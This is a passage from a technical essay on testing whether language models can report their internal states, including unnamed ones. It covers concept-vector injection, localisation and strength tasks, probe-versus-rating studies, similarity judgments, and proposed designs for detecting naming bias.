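Here φ is the height of the bell curve. These formulas produced the last two rows of the table. When d′ is 0, they give 1/m, the accuracy of a blind guess.

A preference for certain places can still distort the result. Suppose a model picks the first of two places in 95% of trials when the signal is in the first, and in 40% when it is in the second. With the signal in each place equally often, the model is right in (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5% of trials. Its sensitivity is d′ = [z(0.95) − z(0.40)]/√2 = 1.34, and an unbiased respondent with the same sensitivity would be right in 83%. Balancing the places this way prevents a preference alone from raising the score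 above chance, but the preference can still lower the score of a model that detects the signal.

A language model processes text from left to right, so a change in one sentence can affect how it processes later sentences but not earlier ones. Results for each sentence position are therefore more informative than an average alone.

Godet turned this idea into a test in which the model reads five numbered sentences, one of which carries an injected concept vector. The researcher writes the start of the answer, up to the word "SENTENCE", and the model supplies the number. Each vector is injected into all five sentences in turn, so a vector that always made the model say "3" would produce a correct answer only one time in five. Models with about a billion parameters or more beat the 20% expected by chance. Gemma 3 27B got 49 of 50 predictions right at its best layer.

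Godet, who was initially sceptical, suggests that models can detect an injection but are unwilling or unable to say so, and that localisation works because it doesn't require them to say that one occurred. This resembles the suppression explanation. However, the detection and localisation experiments also differ in where the vector is added and how much text the model has to compare, so suppression isn't the only possible reason for the better localisation results.

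Hahami and colleagues ran the test on six models with 1,000 vectors. At the best combination of layer and strength, Llama 3.2 1B did no better than chance (20%), while the 3B model was right about 65% of the time and the 8B model about 88%. Accuracy was much lower at other settings. In a version with ten sentences, where chance was 10%, the 8B model reached 100% at its best setting but averaged 16.8% across all settings. If the setting is tuned only on nameable states, accuracy on unnamed ones could therefore be much lower than at their own best setting.

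Half of the 1,000 vectors came from single nouns such as "aardvarks", and half from contrasts between two sets of sentences, for example about deterministic and probabilistic algorithms. These contrasts usually take a phrase to describe, yet Hahami and colleagues report similar patterns of accuracy for both halves. This is some evidence that localisation doesn't depend on a concept having a one-word name. We can't infer much from it about states that would take a paragraph to describe, because a model wrote most of the sentences to illustrate a concept that already had a label.

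It is less clear whether the models detect that the change was internal. When others reran Godet's test on Qwen 2.5 14B, the model picked the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when asked about an injected thought and 90.0% when asked which sentence was the most abstract. It picked that sentence only 4.6% of the time when asked which one it preferred, so the injection did not simply make it answer every question with that sentence's number. In another rerun, nothing was injected but one sentence contained typos, and Qwen named that sentence as the one with the injected thought every time. When one sentence had typos and another had an injection, it chose the one with typos 94% of the time.

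Qwen seems to pick the sentence that stands out. This doesn't count as introspection under stricter definitions, but it is still useful for measuring naming bias. If patterns with names stand out and equally strong patterns without names don't, the model's reports will favour the named ones, whatever origin it attributes to the patterns.

### Ten positions and the option of "none"

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, combines detection and localisation. The model reads a list of ten labelled words, and the researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or add nothing. The model must answer with a label or "none". The researchers take the allowed answer that scores highest as the first token, so the model has no text of its own to draw on and nobody has to grade a description.

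| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results depended heavily on the labels. Gemma found 84% of injections when the positions were labelled with the digits 0 to 9 in order, but 39% when they were labelled with number words in random order. Without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" on 97% of prompts with letters in order and on only 13% with shuffled digits. Results for two groups of states are therefore comparable only if the model is given the same labels for both.

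One control tested whether the models were reacting to a word that seemed out of place. The researchers replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept and injected nothing. The models pointed to the replaced word in 1% to 11% of trials, depending on the model and the labels. Misspelt sentences fooled Qwen in Godet's test, but the ten words here were already unrelated, so another unrelated word probably didn't stand out.

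The other control used random directions of the same length as the concept vectors, with 180,000 trials for each model. Qwen found the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none. These scores are below 10% because "none" was an allowed answer and the models usually gave it. Qwen named a position in 3.4% of trials, Llama in 24.9% and Gemma in 4.6%, about as often as with no injection, or less often.

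The added vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to. A detector that responded to any large disturbance would have reacted, so the researchers conclude that the models respond to the content of an injection and not merely to its presence. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's seemingly contrary finding that models noticed injections without being able to name what was injected. A model could react only to certain kinds of pattern and still be unable to tell which of them is present.

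The position at which a random direction was injected affected the answers of all three models, though the average scores don't show this. If the position had no effect, 10% of the answers that named a position should have been right. The share was 25% (0.84/3.37) for Qwen and 27% for Llama. Gemma gave about 8,000 such answers and all of them were wrong, although guessing should have made about 800 correct, so the injection steered its answers away from the right position. These answers may come mostly from the few prompts on which the models name a position even without an injection, so the effect could be limited to those prompts.

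The study's analysis of how the models produce their answers suggests that a model might answer "none" even when it has information about where an unnamed pattern is. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers found a group of 32 heads that affected whether a model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer that affected which position it named. When the researchers gave the 32 heads the values those heads would have had without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even if the later heads still carried the location.

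An evaluator can check whether a model that answers "none" has still located the state. The experiment already records a score for each of the ten labels, so the evaluator can ignore "none" and see whether the correct position scores highest among the rest. Reporting accuracy with and without "none" separates a failure to locate the state from a failure to report it.

### What the random directions lack

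Concepts were located about half of the time, and random directions almost never. This difference could reflect a large naming bias, since concepts have names and random directions don't. But it could also be due entirely to random directions having no role in the model's processing.

The study supports this second explanation by comparing concepts that all have names. The models located some of them far better than others. In the heads that affected whether a model named a position, the well-located concepts produced changes only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as the rest did, but those changes matched what the heads were reading 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A random direction has almost no chance of matching anything the heads read, so we would not need its lack of a word to explain its failure.

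Selection makes the difference larger, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best and did not screen the random directions. This was reasonable for a study of how localisation works, which needs cases where it succeeds. A study of naming bias should screen both groups the same way or screen neither.

A better comparison would use the same ten-position task with unnamed patterns that the model does use, such as poorly labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. The evaluator would match them with named concepts on length, effect on behaviour and the other properties that affect reports. If the model located both groups equally well, the fact that it doesn't use random directions would explain its failure to locate them. If it located the named concepts better despite the matching, a naming bias in detection would be the more likely explanation. The evaluator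 doesn't need a description of the unnamed patterns, because the correct answer is always a position.

### Training a model to locate injections

Hahami and colleagues also tried to teach localisation. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and trained the model to give that sentence's number. Their most successful version used concept vectors and picked a new injection layer at random each time. On concepts not seen in training, it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 9.6% to 60.6%, the 3B model from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%.

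Training on random directions raised the 1B model only to 14.9%. The test used concept vectors in every case, so a model that had learned to find only random directions would have scored just as badly. The low score therefore doesn't show that models can't learn to notice patterns without a meaning. The results for the two larger models don't settle the question either, because the main table gives them exactly the same scores after training on random directions as before it, while an appendix gives the 8B model 10.0%.

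This kind of training could still be useful, because it rewards the model only for pointing, not for using a word. An evaluator could train one copy of a model on named concepts and another on unnamed features, then test both copies on both kinds of state. If the copy trained on unnamed features learned to find them as well as the other copy finds concepts, the original difficulty probably came from a lack of practice. But the result would describe what a model can learn to report. To find out how far to trust an existing model's reports, an evaluator has to test it without this training.

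### Which of two injections is stronger

In a strength comparison, Hahami and colleagues inject the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, such as 3 and 7, and ask the model which sentence has the stronger injection. They then swap the strengths and ask again, so a model that always picks the first sentence scores exactly 50%. At the best settings, with vectors from contrasting sentences, Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters answered correctly about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time.

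The averages over all settings were again much lower. Before training, the three Llama models scored 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%, all below chance. A preference for one position can't explain these scores, because the swap cancels it. At some settings, the models must have picked the weaker injection more often than the stronger one. There they were sensitive to the difference but gave the wrong answer, perhaps because a very strong injection disrupts its sentence so much that the model picks the other one. Training on localisation raised the smallest model's average to at most 52.2%, which Hahami and colleagues describe as generalisation to a new task, though it is still close to chance.

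Strength comparisons could also put named and unnamed states on a common scale. Psychologists compare different kinds of sensation by adjusting one until people judge it as strong as the other. An evaluator could inject "bread" into one sentence at a fixed strength and an unnamed pattern into the other, then vary the pattern's strength until the model picks each sentence equally often. Suppose this happens with "bread" at strength 4 and the unnamed pattern at strength 10. If the two vectors have the same length, the pattern has to be injected 2.5 times as strongly as "bread" to match it.

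That ratio alone would not measure naming bias, because pattern 17 may also have less effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. The evaluator could test this by measuring how strong each pattern must be to change, say, the model's choices between activities. If pattern 17 also needs 2.5 times the strength of "bread" to change those choices as much, the model's judgments of strength reflect the pattern's actual influence. If it needs no more strength than "bread", the judgments understate its influence.

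### Choosing the concept from a list

Forced choice can also be used to test whether a model can identify which state is present, by having it pick from a list of concepts. This seems harder for models than judging strength. In an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami and colleagues found that the model could sort injections into four grades of strength with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% by chance. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to pick the injected concept from a list.

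Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had more success with Qwen. They injected one of nine concepts, removed the injection and asked for the concept's number in a list whose order changed from trial to trial. They read the answer with the logit lens two layers before the end of the model, where it was clearest. When the prompt correctly described the injection and included the explanatory document, the right number received 30% of the probability on average, compared with 11% by chance.

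| Injected concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability of choosing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

Qwen gave "programming" and "truth" three quarters of the probability overall, so much of its success with these two came from a preference for them. It responded most distinctively to "love", judging by the ratio in the last column. It showed no sign of recognising "bread", a common word for a concrete thing, so including a state's name on the list is not enough to make the state identifiable. Offering the concepts in pairs would control for these preferences better. The evaluator would inject each member of a pair equally often and calculate d′ from how the model's choices change with the injected concept.

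The design also shows why lists are hard to use with unnamed states. The model answers with a digit, but it can pick the right one only by matching the state to a word on the list. An unnamed state could be listed as "pattern 17", but the model would have no way to match that label to the state.

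## Rating scales and similarity judgments

A list of names doesn't help a model identify pattern 17, but the model might still be able to rate how strong the pattern is. Psychologists have asked people to rate their moods on numerical scales for nearly a century. Although an answer such as "7" doesn't require a word for the mood, the question "How happy are you right now, from 0 to 9?" relies on the word "happy". Researchers can't ask a model the same question about pattern 17 until it has learned what that label refers to.

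Ratings can still show how accurately a model reports the strength of a state that has a name. If the model rates named states inaccurately, an inaccurate rating of an unnamed state would be little evidence of the effect of lacking a word.

### How well ratings follow a named state

Martorell's *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (March 2026) concluded that ratings track a model's internal states. *Don't Ask*, a much larger version that Martorell published with Bianchi in October, comes close to the opposite conclusion.

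In both versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash plays a human user and talks with the model for ten turns about something like moving to a new city. The researchers then go back to each turn, add a question such as how happy the model is right now, and record its rating. The question and rating don't appear in later turns. The questions cover four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state, the researchers make a probe by comparing the model's activations when it answers under two opposite instructions, such as "be sad" and "be happy".

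Models tend to repeat the same few digits, which hides small changes. The researchers therefore calculate an average from the probability p(i) that the model gives to each digit i:

r = Σ i · p(i)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the digits 6, 7 and 8, its rating is the probability-weighted average, 7.1. If the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped, the rating falls to 6.9, although 7 is still the most likely digit.

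The October version tests 32 combinations of model and state, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 conversations for each. Martorell and Bianchi read the probe during the model's last ordinary response before the question and again as the model starts to answer it. They also removed trends over the ten turns, because ratings and probe readings often moved in opposite directions. On average, ratings of wellbeing rose by 0.70 points while the probe's reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations.

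| | Probe read before the question | Probe read after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a significant positive association | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variance in ratings that the probe explains in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |
| Variance explained across all 32 combinations | 1.0% | 8.4% |

The ratings provide almost no information about the model's state before the question, because the question itself changes that state. The probe's reading at the start of the rating differed from its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary response by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking how long the last response was had a similar effect, so the change doesn't come from talking about feelings. Every question included an instruction to output only a number, which may be partly responsible, but the researchers didn't try other formats.

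An experiment on LLaMA 3B supports the same interpretation. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations only before the question, the rating barely changed for three of the four states, although the probe's reading shifted by 9 to 16 standard deviations. Adding it only from the question onwards had 68–104% of the effect of adding it throughout. Asking the models how they had felt while writing their last response hardly helped either.

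The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. Even after the question, the probe for that state had the strongest association with the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and with four probes, chance alone would give 8. A model's ratings of itself were nearly as closely related to its ratings of how the user seemed as to its ratings of how "the assistant" seemed.

Some of the 13.6% may not reflect the rated state, since a probe applied just before the answer could pick up the number the model is about to give. The study also used compressed versions of fairly small models, and larger ones might do better. Among the models it tested, however, ratings did not follow the earlier state more closely as size increased.

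### Why the two versions disagree

The March version studied mainly LLaMA 3B, in 40 conversations. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the probe reading taken before the question was between 0.40 and 0.76, depending on the state. For one state in LLaMA 8B, the probe explained about 93% of the variance. In the October version, none of the four associations in LLaMA 3B was significant when the probe was read before the question.

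The two measures of association that Martorell defined in March don't correct for trends over the conversation, but this can't fully explain the drop. Even without that correction, 7 of the 32 associations in the October version are significantly positive and 11 are significantly negative. The topics and the statistical model also changed, so we can't trace the drop to a single cause. The October result deserves more weight because it covers more models and compares readings before and after the question.

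The one finding that held up in both versions is that adding a probe's direction to the activations usually moved the rating the expected way. In the October version, this happened in 25 of the 32 combinations, and switching from a push towards one pole to an equal push towards the other changed the average rating by about one to two points. So ratings do depend on something inside the model, but mostly on its state while it answers.

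Numerical reports can be more accurate for lasting traits. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of options when choosing between them. The models' reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights revealed by their choices, and at about 0.75 after training on accurate reports. This training also improved their reports of weights they had not been trained to use. But each attribute had a name, and a weight that guides many decisions is easier to learn about than a state that lasts for a few words.

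### Rating an unnamed state on a named scale

An evaluator could inject pattern 17 and ask the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. The four ratings would describe the pattern without naming it, but the description could be badly misleading because the scales are so unspecific.

Martorell and Bianchi tested 20 random directions in each of two small models. In LLaMA 1B, the probe for focus changed the rating of focus by only 0.03 points, while one random direction changed it by 3.96. A researcher who saw only the ratings would think the random direction had a large effect on the model's focus. The model may be reporting an unnamed disturbance in the only terms the question allows, or the disturbance may make some digits more likely than others.

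The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the words at the ends of the scale with examples. They can ask which of two states the model has just been in is closer to the state being rated, instead of asking where that state lies between "sad" and "happy".

### Pairs, triplets and maps

People can judge whether two smells are alike without being able to name either, and enough of these judgments show how they organise smells. The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar each pair is. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 items need 6 ratings and 20 need 190.

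Another method is to show respondents three items and ask which is the odd one out. This removes differences in how respondents use a scale, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. The third item also provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, milk and wine may go together as drinks. The researchers collected 1.45 million such choices about photographs of 1,854 objects, which covered only about 0.13% of the possible triplets.

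Multidimensional scaling turns the judgments into a map. A computer places each item at a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the reported differences as closely as possible. Only these distances matter, so rotating or reflecting the map makes no difference.

If the items are states inside a model, researchers can also measure how far apart the states are in its activations. Representational similarity analysis correlates these distances with the reported ones across pairs of states. A high correlation means that the model tends to report two states as similar when their activations are similar, whether or not anyone can say what the states are.

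This example uses two named states, bread and ocean, and two unnamed ones, patterns 17 and 23. The models report differences on a scale from 0 (identical) to 10. The figures below are invented.

| Pair | Distance in activations | Reported by model 1 | Reported by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and ocean | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bread and pattern 17 | 0.4 | 3 | 8 |
| Bread and pattern 23 | 0.8 | 7 | 8 |
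| Ocean and pattern 17 | 0.7 | 8 | 8 |
| Ocean and pattern 23 | 0.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Patterns 17 and 23 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

A two-dimensional map reproduces the activation distances to within 0.01, with bread at (0, 0), ocean at (0.9, 0), pattern 17 at (0.27, 0.30) and pattern 23 at (0.76, 0.26). Pattern 17 is closer to bread and pattern 23 is closer to ocean. In a triplet of bread, ocean and pattern 17, the closest pair is bread and pattern 17, so ocean should be the odd one out.

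To compare the reports with the activations, rank the six pairs from closest to furthest in each column and let d be the difference between a pair's two ranks. For model 1, the ranks differ by one place for two of the pairs, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94

Model 2 reports that both patterns are equally far from every named state and nearly the same as each other. It seems to treat them both as just "strange". Its rank correlation is still 0.51, because it gets the largest distance right and puts the two patterns fairly close together. An overall correlation can therefore hide a complete failure to tell unnamed states apart. The failure is visible in the four pairs that combine a named state with an unnamed one, where model 1 has a correlation of 0.80 and model 2 gives the same answer every time.

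Four states are too few for a good test. Each state appears in three pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. The evaluator can instead shuffle the labels of the states and count how often a shuffled version fits as well as the real one. Four states can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. Eight states can be ordered in 40,320 ways, which allows much smaller p-values.

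### What language models' similarity judgments have shown

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of colours, tones and other stimuli that the models knew only from text. For colours, the prompt gave two web colour codes and three example ratings from people. The table shows the correlation with human judgments for the best model in each case.

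| Stimuli | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

The lower figures don't always mean the model did badly, since two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.46 for consonants. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's judgments placed the colours roughly in a circle, like the colour wheel. A map of GPT-3's judgments of pitch formed a spiral in which tones an octave apart lay close together, as they do for Western listeners.

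GPT-4 could process images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colours than for pitch or taste. Its explanations mentioned octaves, harmonic ratios and the places in the mouth where speakers form consonants, so the models may have based their similarity judgments on textbook facts. The study aimed to learn how much about perception can be recovered from text, so this possibility doesn't undermine it. It would be a serious problem if the answers were used as evidence about internal states.

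Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, list studies that used the same approach for smells, numbers and the roles that people and things play in sentences. Other studies calculate similarities from the model's activations instead of asking the model questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concept representations from Llama 3 70B could predict people's odd-one-out choices. Because people disagree with each other, the highest accuracy possible was about 68%, and the representations scored below that.

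*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes the objects in these triplets as "concrete nameable nouns", so the data can't show whether similarity judgments get worse for things that have no name.

A model's similarity judgments may also vary with the task used to elicit them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared different ways of eliciting the relations among 30 concepts, including a task that asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. People's answers were consistent across tasks, but those of the models available at the time were not. Newer models may be more consistent, but an evaluator should check that pairwise ratings and triplet choices produce similar maps before relying on either.

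### Is X more like A or B?

All these studies compare things the model reads about. To compare states, an evaluator could inject vector A at one place in a fixed text, vector B at a second place and vector X at a third. The model would then have to say whether what happened at the third place was more like what happened at the first or the second. Audio engineers use a similar test to find out whether listeners can tell two recordings apart.

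No published study appears to have done this with injected states, so the test described here is a proposal. The closest existing work is the strength comparison by Hahami and colleagues, in which a model chose between two injections of the same vector at different strengths. The proposed test would instead use different vectors at equal strength.

Some models contain many small networks, called experts, and choose a few of them to process each token. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about these choices, including which nearby word had the same top expert as a given word. This question is close to a similarity judgment because it is about whether two internal events match. Its answer can be checked even though nobody has a name for what the expert does.

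Models learned to report their top expert, except when two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided between them. In those cases, the models could only guess. The text was the same whichever expert ranked first, so these cases could have distinguished a report based on the internal state from one inferred from the text. Injection is a stronger test because the experimenter can change the state substantially without changing the text.

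The simplest version makes X identical to A or B, so every trial has a correct answer. The text would contain three neutral passages with number labels, and the evaluator would compare the model's scores for "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer. Some ordinary text should follow each injected word, because in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the attention heads that selected a position attended mainly to the token just after the injected one.

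A model may be biased towards answering "1" or towards choosing whichever vector stands out more, and the vector in the third position may itself push the answer towards "1". Running four trials with each pair of vectors cancels all three effects if the effects are additive. The scores here are invented.

| First place | Second place | Third place (X) | Correct answer | Score for "1" minus score for "2" |
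|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | 1 | 4.0 |
| A | B | B | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | A | A | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | A | B | 1 | 1.5 |

The model answers "1" every time and is right in half the trials, the same accuracy as guessing. Its average score is nevertheless higher when "1" is correct (2.75) than when "2" is correct (1.75). Half of that difference, 0.5, measures how much the match between the states affects the score. A value of zero over many pairs would mean that the match has no effect.

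The four explanations of a missing report predict different results:

- Under *no access*, the match should affect answers about named states but not about unnamed ones.
- Under *nearest word*, it should affect both, though less when the nearest word for A is also the nearest for B.
- Under *common guess*, the model can't tell which state is present, so the match should have little effect in either group if the injections are equally strong.
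- Under *suppression*, performance could be good in both groups, because the question doesn't invite the model to claim that it has feelings.

A better result for named states could still mean either that the model has more access to them or that it forms the word "bread" at two places and matches the words, as a person might sort colours by silently naming them. To tell which, the evaluator can blend two concept vectors in equal steps, from all "bread" to all "ocean", and test whether the model can distinguish neighbouring blends. If it does this well only around the point where its name for the blend changes, it is probably comparing names.

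Once a model can match identical states, X can be a third state that is more similar to A than to B. No answer is then correct by definition, so the evaluator compares the model's choices with the distances between activations. Odd-one-out questions can use the same injections, and they also allow a direct check for the effect of names. The evaluator combines two named states with an unnamed one, keeping all three equally far apart. A model that responds only to distance should pick the unnamed state a third of the time. If the model picks it much more often than that, it is grouping the states by whether they have names, or by something else that the named ones share.

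### Distances that don't behave like distances

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgments lack some properties of distances. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more like China than China was like North Korea. Distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography and Cuba is similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Ku and colleagues note that his objection also applies to language models.

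Model 1 in the earlier example breaks the triangle inequality. It reports a difference of 8 between ocean and pattern 17, but the differences between each of these and pattern 23 add up to only 2 + 5 = 7. Adding 1 to every rating fixes this example, since 9 is no more than 3 + 6. This is a reasonable correction because a rating scale has no fixed zero, and it leaves the rank correlation unchanged. However, it can't correct judgments that depend on which state comes first. In Tversky's example, people compared the less prominent country with the more prominent one, China, more readily than the reverse. A named state might likewise be more prominent than an unnamed one, so the evaluator should ask about each pair in both orders and report the difference between the two ratings before averaging them.

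Textbook knowledge raises a more serious problem. A model that knows the words can say that grief is closer to sorrow than to joy without consulting its current state. Injecting the vectors into a fixed text keeps the words out of the prompt, but a named vector may still bring its word to mind. For named states, the evaluator can measure how similar the words are in meaning and remove that part from the correlation:

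r(RA·W) = (r(RA) − r(RW) r(AW)) / √((1 − r(RW)²)(1 − r(AW)²))

Suppose the reported distances between states correlate at 0.6 with the distances between activations and at 0.7 with the distances between word meanings, and the activation and word-meaning distances correlate at 0.7 with each other. Controlling for word meanings, the correlation between reports and activations is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.22, so most of the apparent match could come from knowing the words. Unnamed states have no word meanings to compare, but if the states come from passages of text, the average word vectors of those passages can be compared instead.

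An evaluator must still decide which distances between activations to use. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made one set of concept vectors from images and another from words. The word vector nearest to an image vector was for the same concept 4% of the time in layer 13, 33% in layer 37 and 67% in layer 53. A model's report could therefore agree with the distances in one layer and contradict those in another. An evaluator who picks the layer with the best match will overestimate the model's accuracy unless they choose the layer using a separate set of states.

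The method used to make the vectors also affects how similar they are. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosine similarity between concept vectors averaged only 0.03, with wide variation between pairs. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports a median of 0.73 for vectors made by subtracting the same contrast texts from different concepts of one genre. The shared subtraction explains at least part of this higher similarity. If a, b and c are equally long and at right angles to one another, then a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though that of a and b is 0. Named and unnamed vectors should therefore be made with the same kind of contrast. Otherwise, one group may look more tightly clustered than the other before the model has judged anything.

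States can be compared by their effects on behaviour, which avoids having to choose a layer. Two states are alike in this sense if they change the model's choices between activities in similar ways. If the model's similarity judgments match both these effects and the activations in several layers, the agreement is unlikely to depend on one way of measuring distance.

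## Teaching an arbitrary label by example

A model can learn an arbitrary label, such as "pattern 17", for one of its own states from examples, as people learn many words without a definition. A researcher shows the model a series of sentences, each marked 0 or 1 according to the model's activations, and then asks it to mark a new sentence. As in localisation tests, the answer is a digit, so the model can report the state without naming it.

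*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method from neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity. For example, someone who fears spiders may look at pictures of them while a display shows a fear score calculated from their brain activity. In the version that tests reporting, the language model only has to predict its score.

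### From activations to a label

The researchers first choose a direction w in the activations of one layer. For each sentence, they average the activations over all its tokens, which gives a vector h̄, and measure how far that vector extends along the direction:

a = w · h̄

The label is 1 if a is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues set the threshold at the median, so about half the sentences have each label and a blind guess is right about 50% of the time.

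In the invented example below, the activations consist of two numbers, w is (0.6, −0.8) and the threshold is 0.5.

| Sentence | Average activations | a | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I returned the wallet I found. | (1, 3) | −1.8 | 0 |
| I read my sister's diary. | (4, 1) | 1.6 | 1 |
| I watered my neighbour's plants. | (2, 2) | −0.4 | 0 |
| I blamed a colleague for my mistake. | (5, 2) | 1.4 | 1 |
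| I kept the extra change. | (3, 1) | 1.0 | ? |

The prompt contains only the sentences and the first four labels. In the instructions, the researchers describe the label as a score for "the activation of your brain" and ask the model to work out how it is calculated. Each sentence appears as if the model had just written it in reply to "Say something", a request that gives no hint about the direction. After the last sentence, the researchers compare the model's scores for "1" and "0" as the next token. The correct answer here is 1, because 1.0 is above the threshold.

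Nothing in the prompt describes the direction w. With a different direction, the same sentences would have different labels, and the model would have to learn a different rule. The label lasts only for one conversation, unlike a new word that researchers teach a model through training.

### Which directions the models learned

Li and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,200 sentences from a collection called ETHICS, each describing acceptable or wrong behaviour in the first person. They used half to find directions and the other half to test the models.

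One direction in each layer had a clear meaning, morality. Li and colleagues found it by training a simple classifier to separate acceptable behaviour from wrong behaviour. The other directions were principal components, ranging from the first, along which the activations vary most, to the 512th. Most of these overlapped little or not at all with the morality direction, so they regarded them as having no clear meaning.

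Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as the number of examples grew into the hundreds. Its accuracy on the morality direction rose fastest, soon levelled off, and ended higher than on any principal component. It still learned the components to a substantial degree, and did better on those that explained more of the variance. Accuracy on the same component also differed between layers, and neither the variance it explained nor its overlap with the morality direction accounted for the difference. Li and colleagues show these results as learning curves and don't give numerical accuracies.

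Li and colleagues also compared the model with an "ideal observer", a classifier given all of the model's activations. The observer was much more accurate, so the information was present in the activations but the model didn't use all of it. They conclude that models can report only the directions in a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activations. Their one numerical estimate, between 32 and 128 dimensions, comes from a different task in which models tried to change their activations.

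The size of this space probably depends on the test. A few hundred descriptions of good and bad behaviour differ in a limited number of ways, and a direction that hardly varies among them might vary a great deal in computer code or poetry. The late components are also doubtful examples of states, because with 600 sentences at most 599 components can have any variance, so the 512th is likely to reflect quirks of those sentences more than anything the model regularly computes.

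### Meaning, variance or an easy rule?

The morality direction's advantage looks like a naming bias, since "wrong" is a common word and the components have no obvious names. But it could also come from variance, or from how easy the rule is to work out from the sentences.

Variance can't be the whole explanation. By definition, the first principal component explains the most variance in the sentences used to find it, yet the model did better on the morality direction. Among the components, variance seems to matter, although it has no direct effect on the labels. Multiplying every activation along a direction by ten would also multiply the median by ten, so every sentence would keep its label.

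How much activations vary along a direction may affect how easily the direction is learned more than whether the model has access to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so many directions will fit all the labels in a few hundred examples. A typical classifier will favour directions along which the activations vary strongly, because these need smaller weights. Even an observer with full access would therefore tend to learn the late components more slowly, since activations vary less along them. An evaluator can separate access from learning by giving the observer the same examples as the model and comparing how well each learns each direction.

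The remaining explanations are hard to separate in this experiment. A reader of the invented table can see that the wrong actions are labelled 1. The model may likewise recognise the familiar distinction between right and wrong, attach the label to it and judge the next sentence. The answer contains no word for the state, but having a word or concept for it may still have made the rule easier to learn.

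Singh and colleagues removed the familiar distinction by shuffling the morality labels before training the classifier. The classifier still produces a direction in the activations, and every sentence still has a value along it, but the direction no longer corresponds to right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the more common label. A shortage of examples was not the only cause, because a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts very long prompts also failed when it had enough examples to determine the direction.

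This result shows that models learn some directions in their activations better than others, but meaning may not explain the difference. The shuffled direction may also have less variance and, like a random vector, may play no part in the model's processing. A better comparison would be with a direction that the model uses but that takes a paragraph to describe. If the model learned this direction more slowly than morality, with variance and the other properties matched, the lack of a ready word would be a more likely cause.

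### What an outsider can infer from the sentences

A more basic objection is that the model may not be reporting its activations. Its activations depend on the sentences, so someone who has never seen the activations might be able to predict a label calculated from them by reading the words alone.

Singh and colleagues tested this for the first principal component. They gave a simple classifier only the average of each sentence's word vectors, before any layer of the model had processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat Llama. This result also undermines the assumption that the components have no clear meaning, since a component that overlaps little with morality can still follow a sentence's topic or length.

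The objection affects the measurement of naming bias even for an evaluator who doesn't require privileged access. If the model takes the label from the words, the label isn't grounded in its activations, and differences between directions would show which patterns are easiest to find in text.

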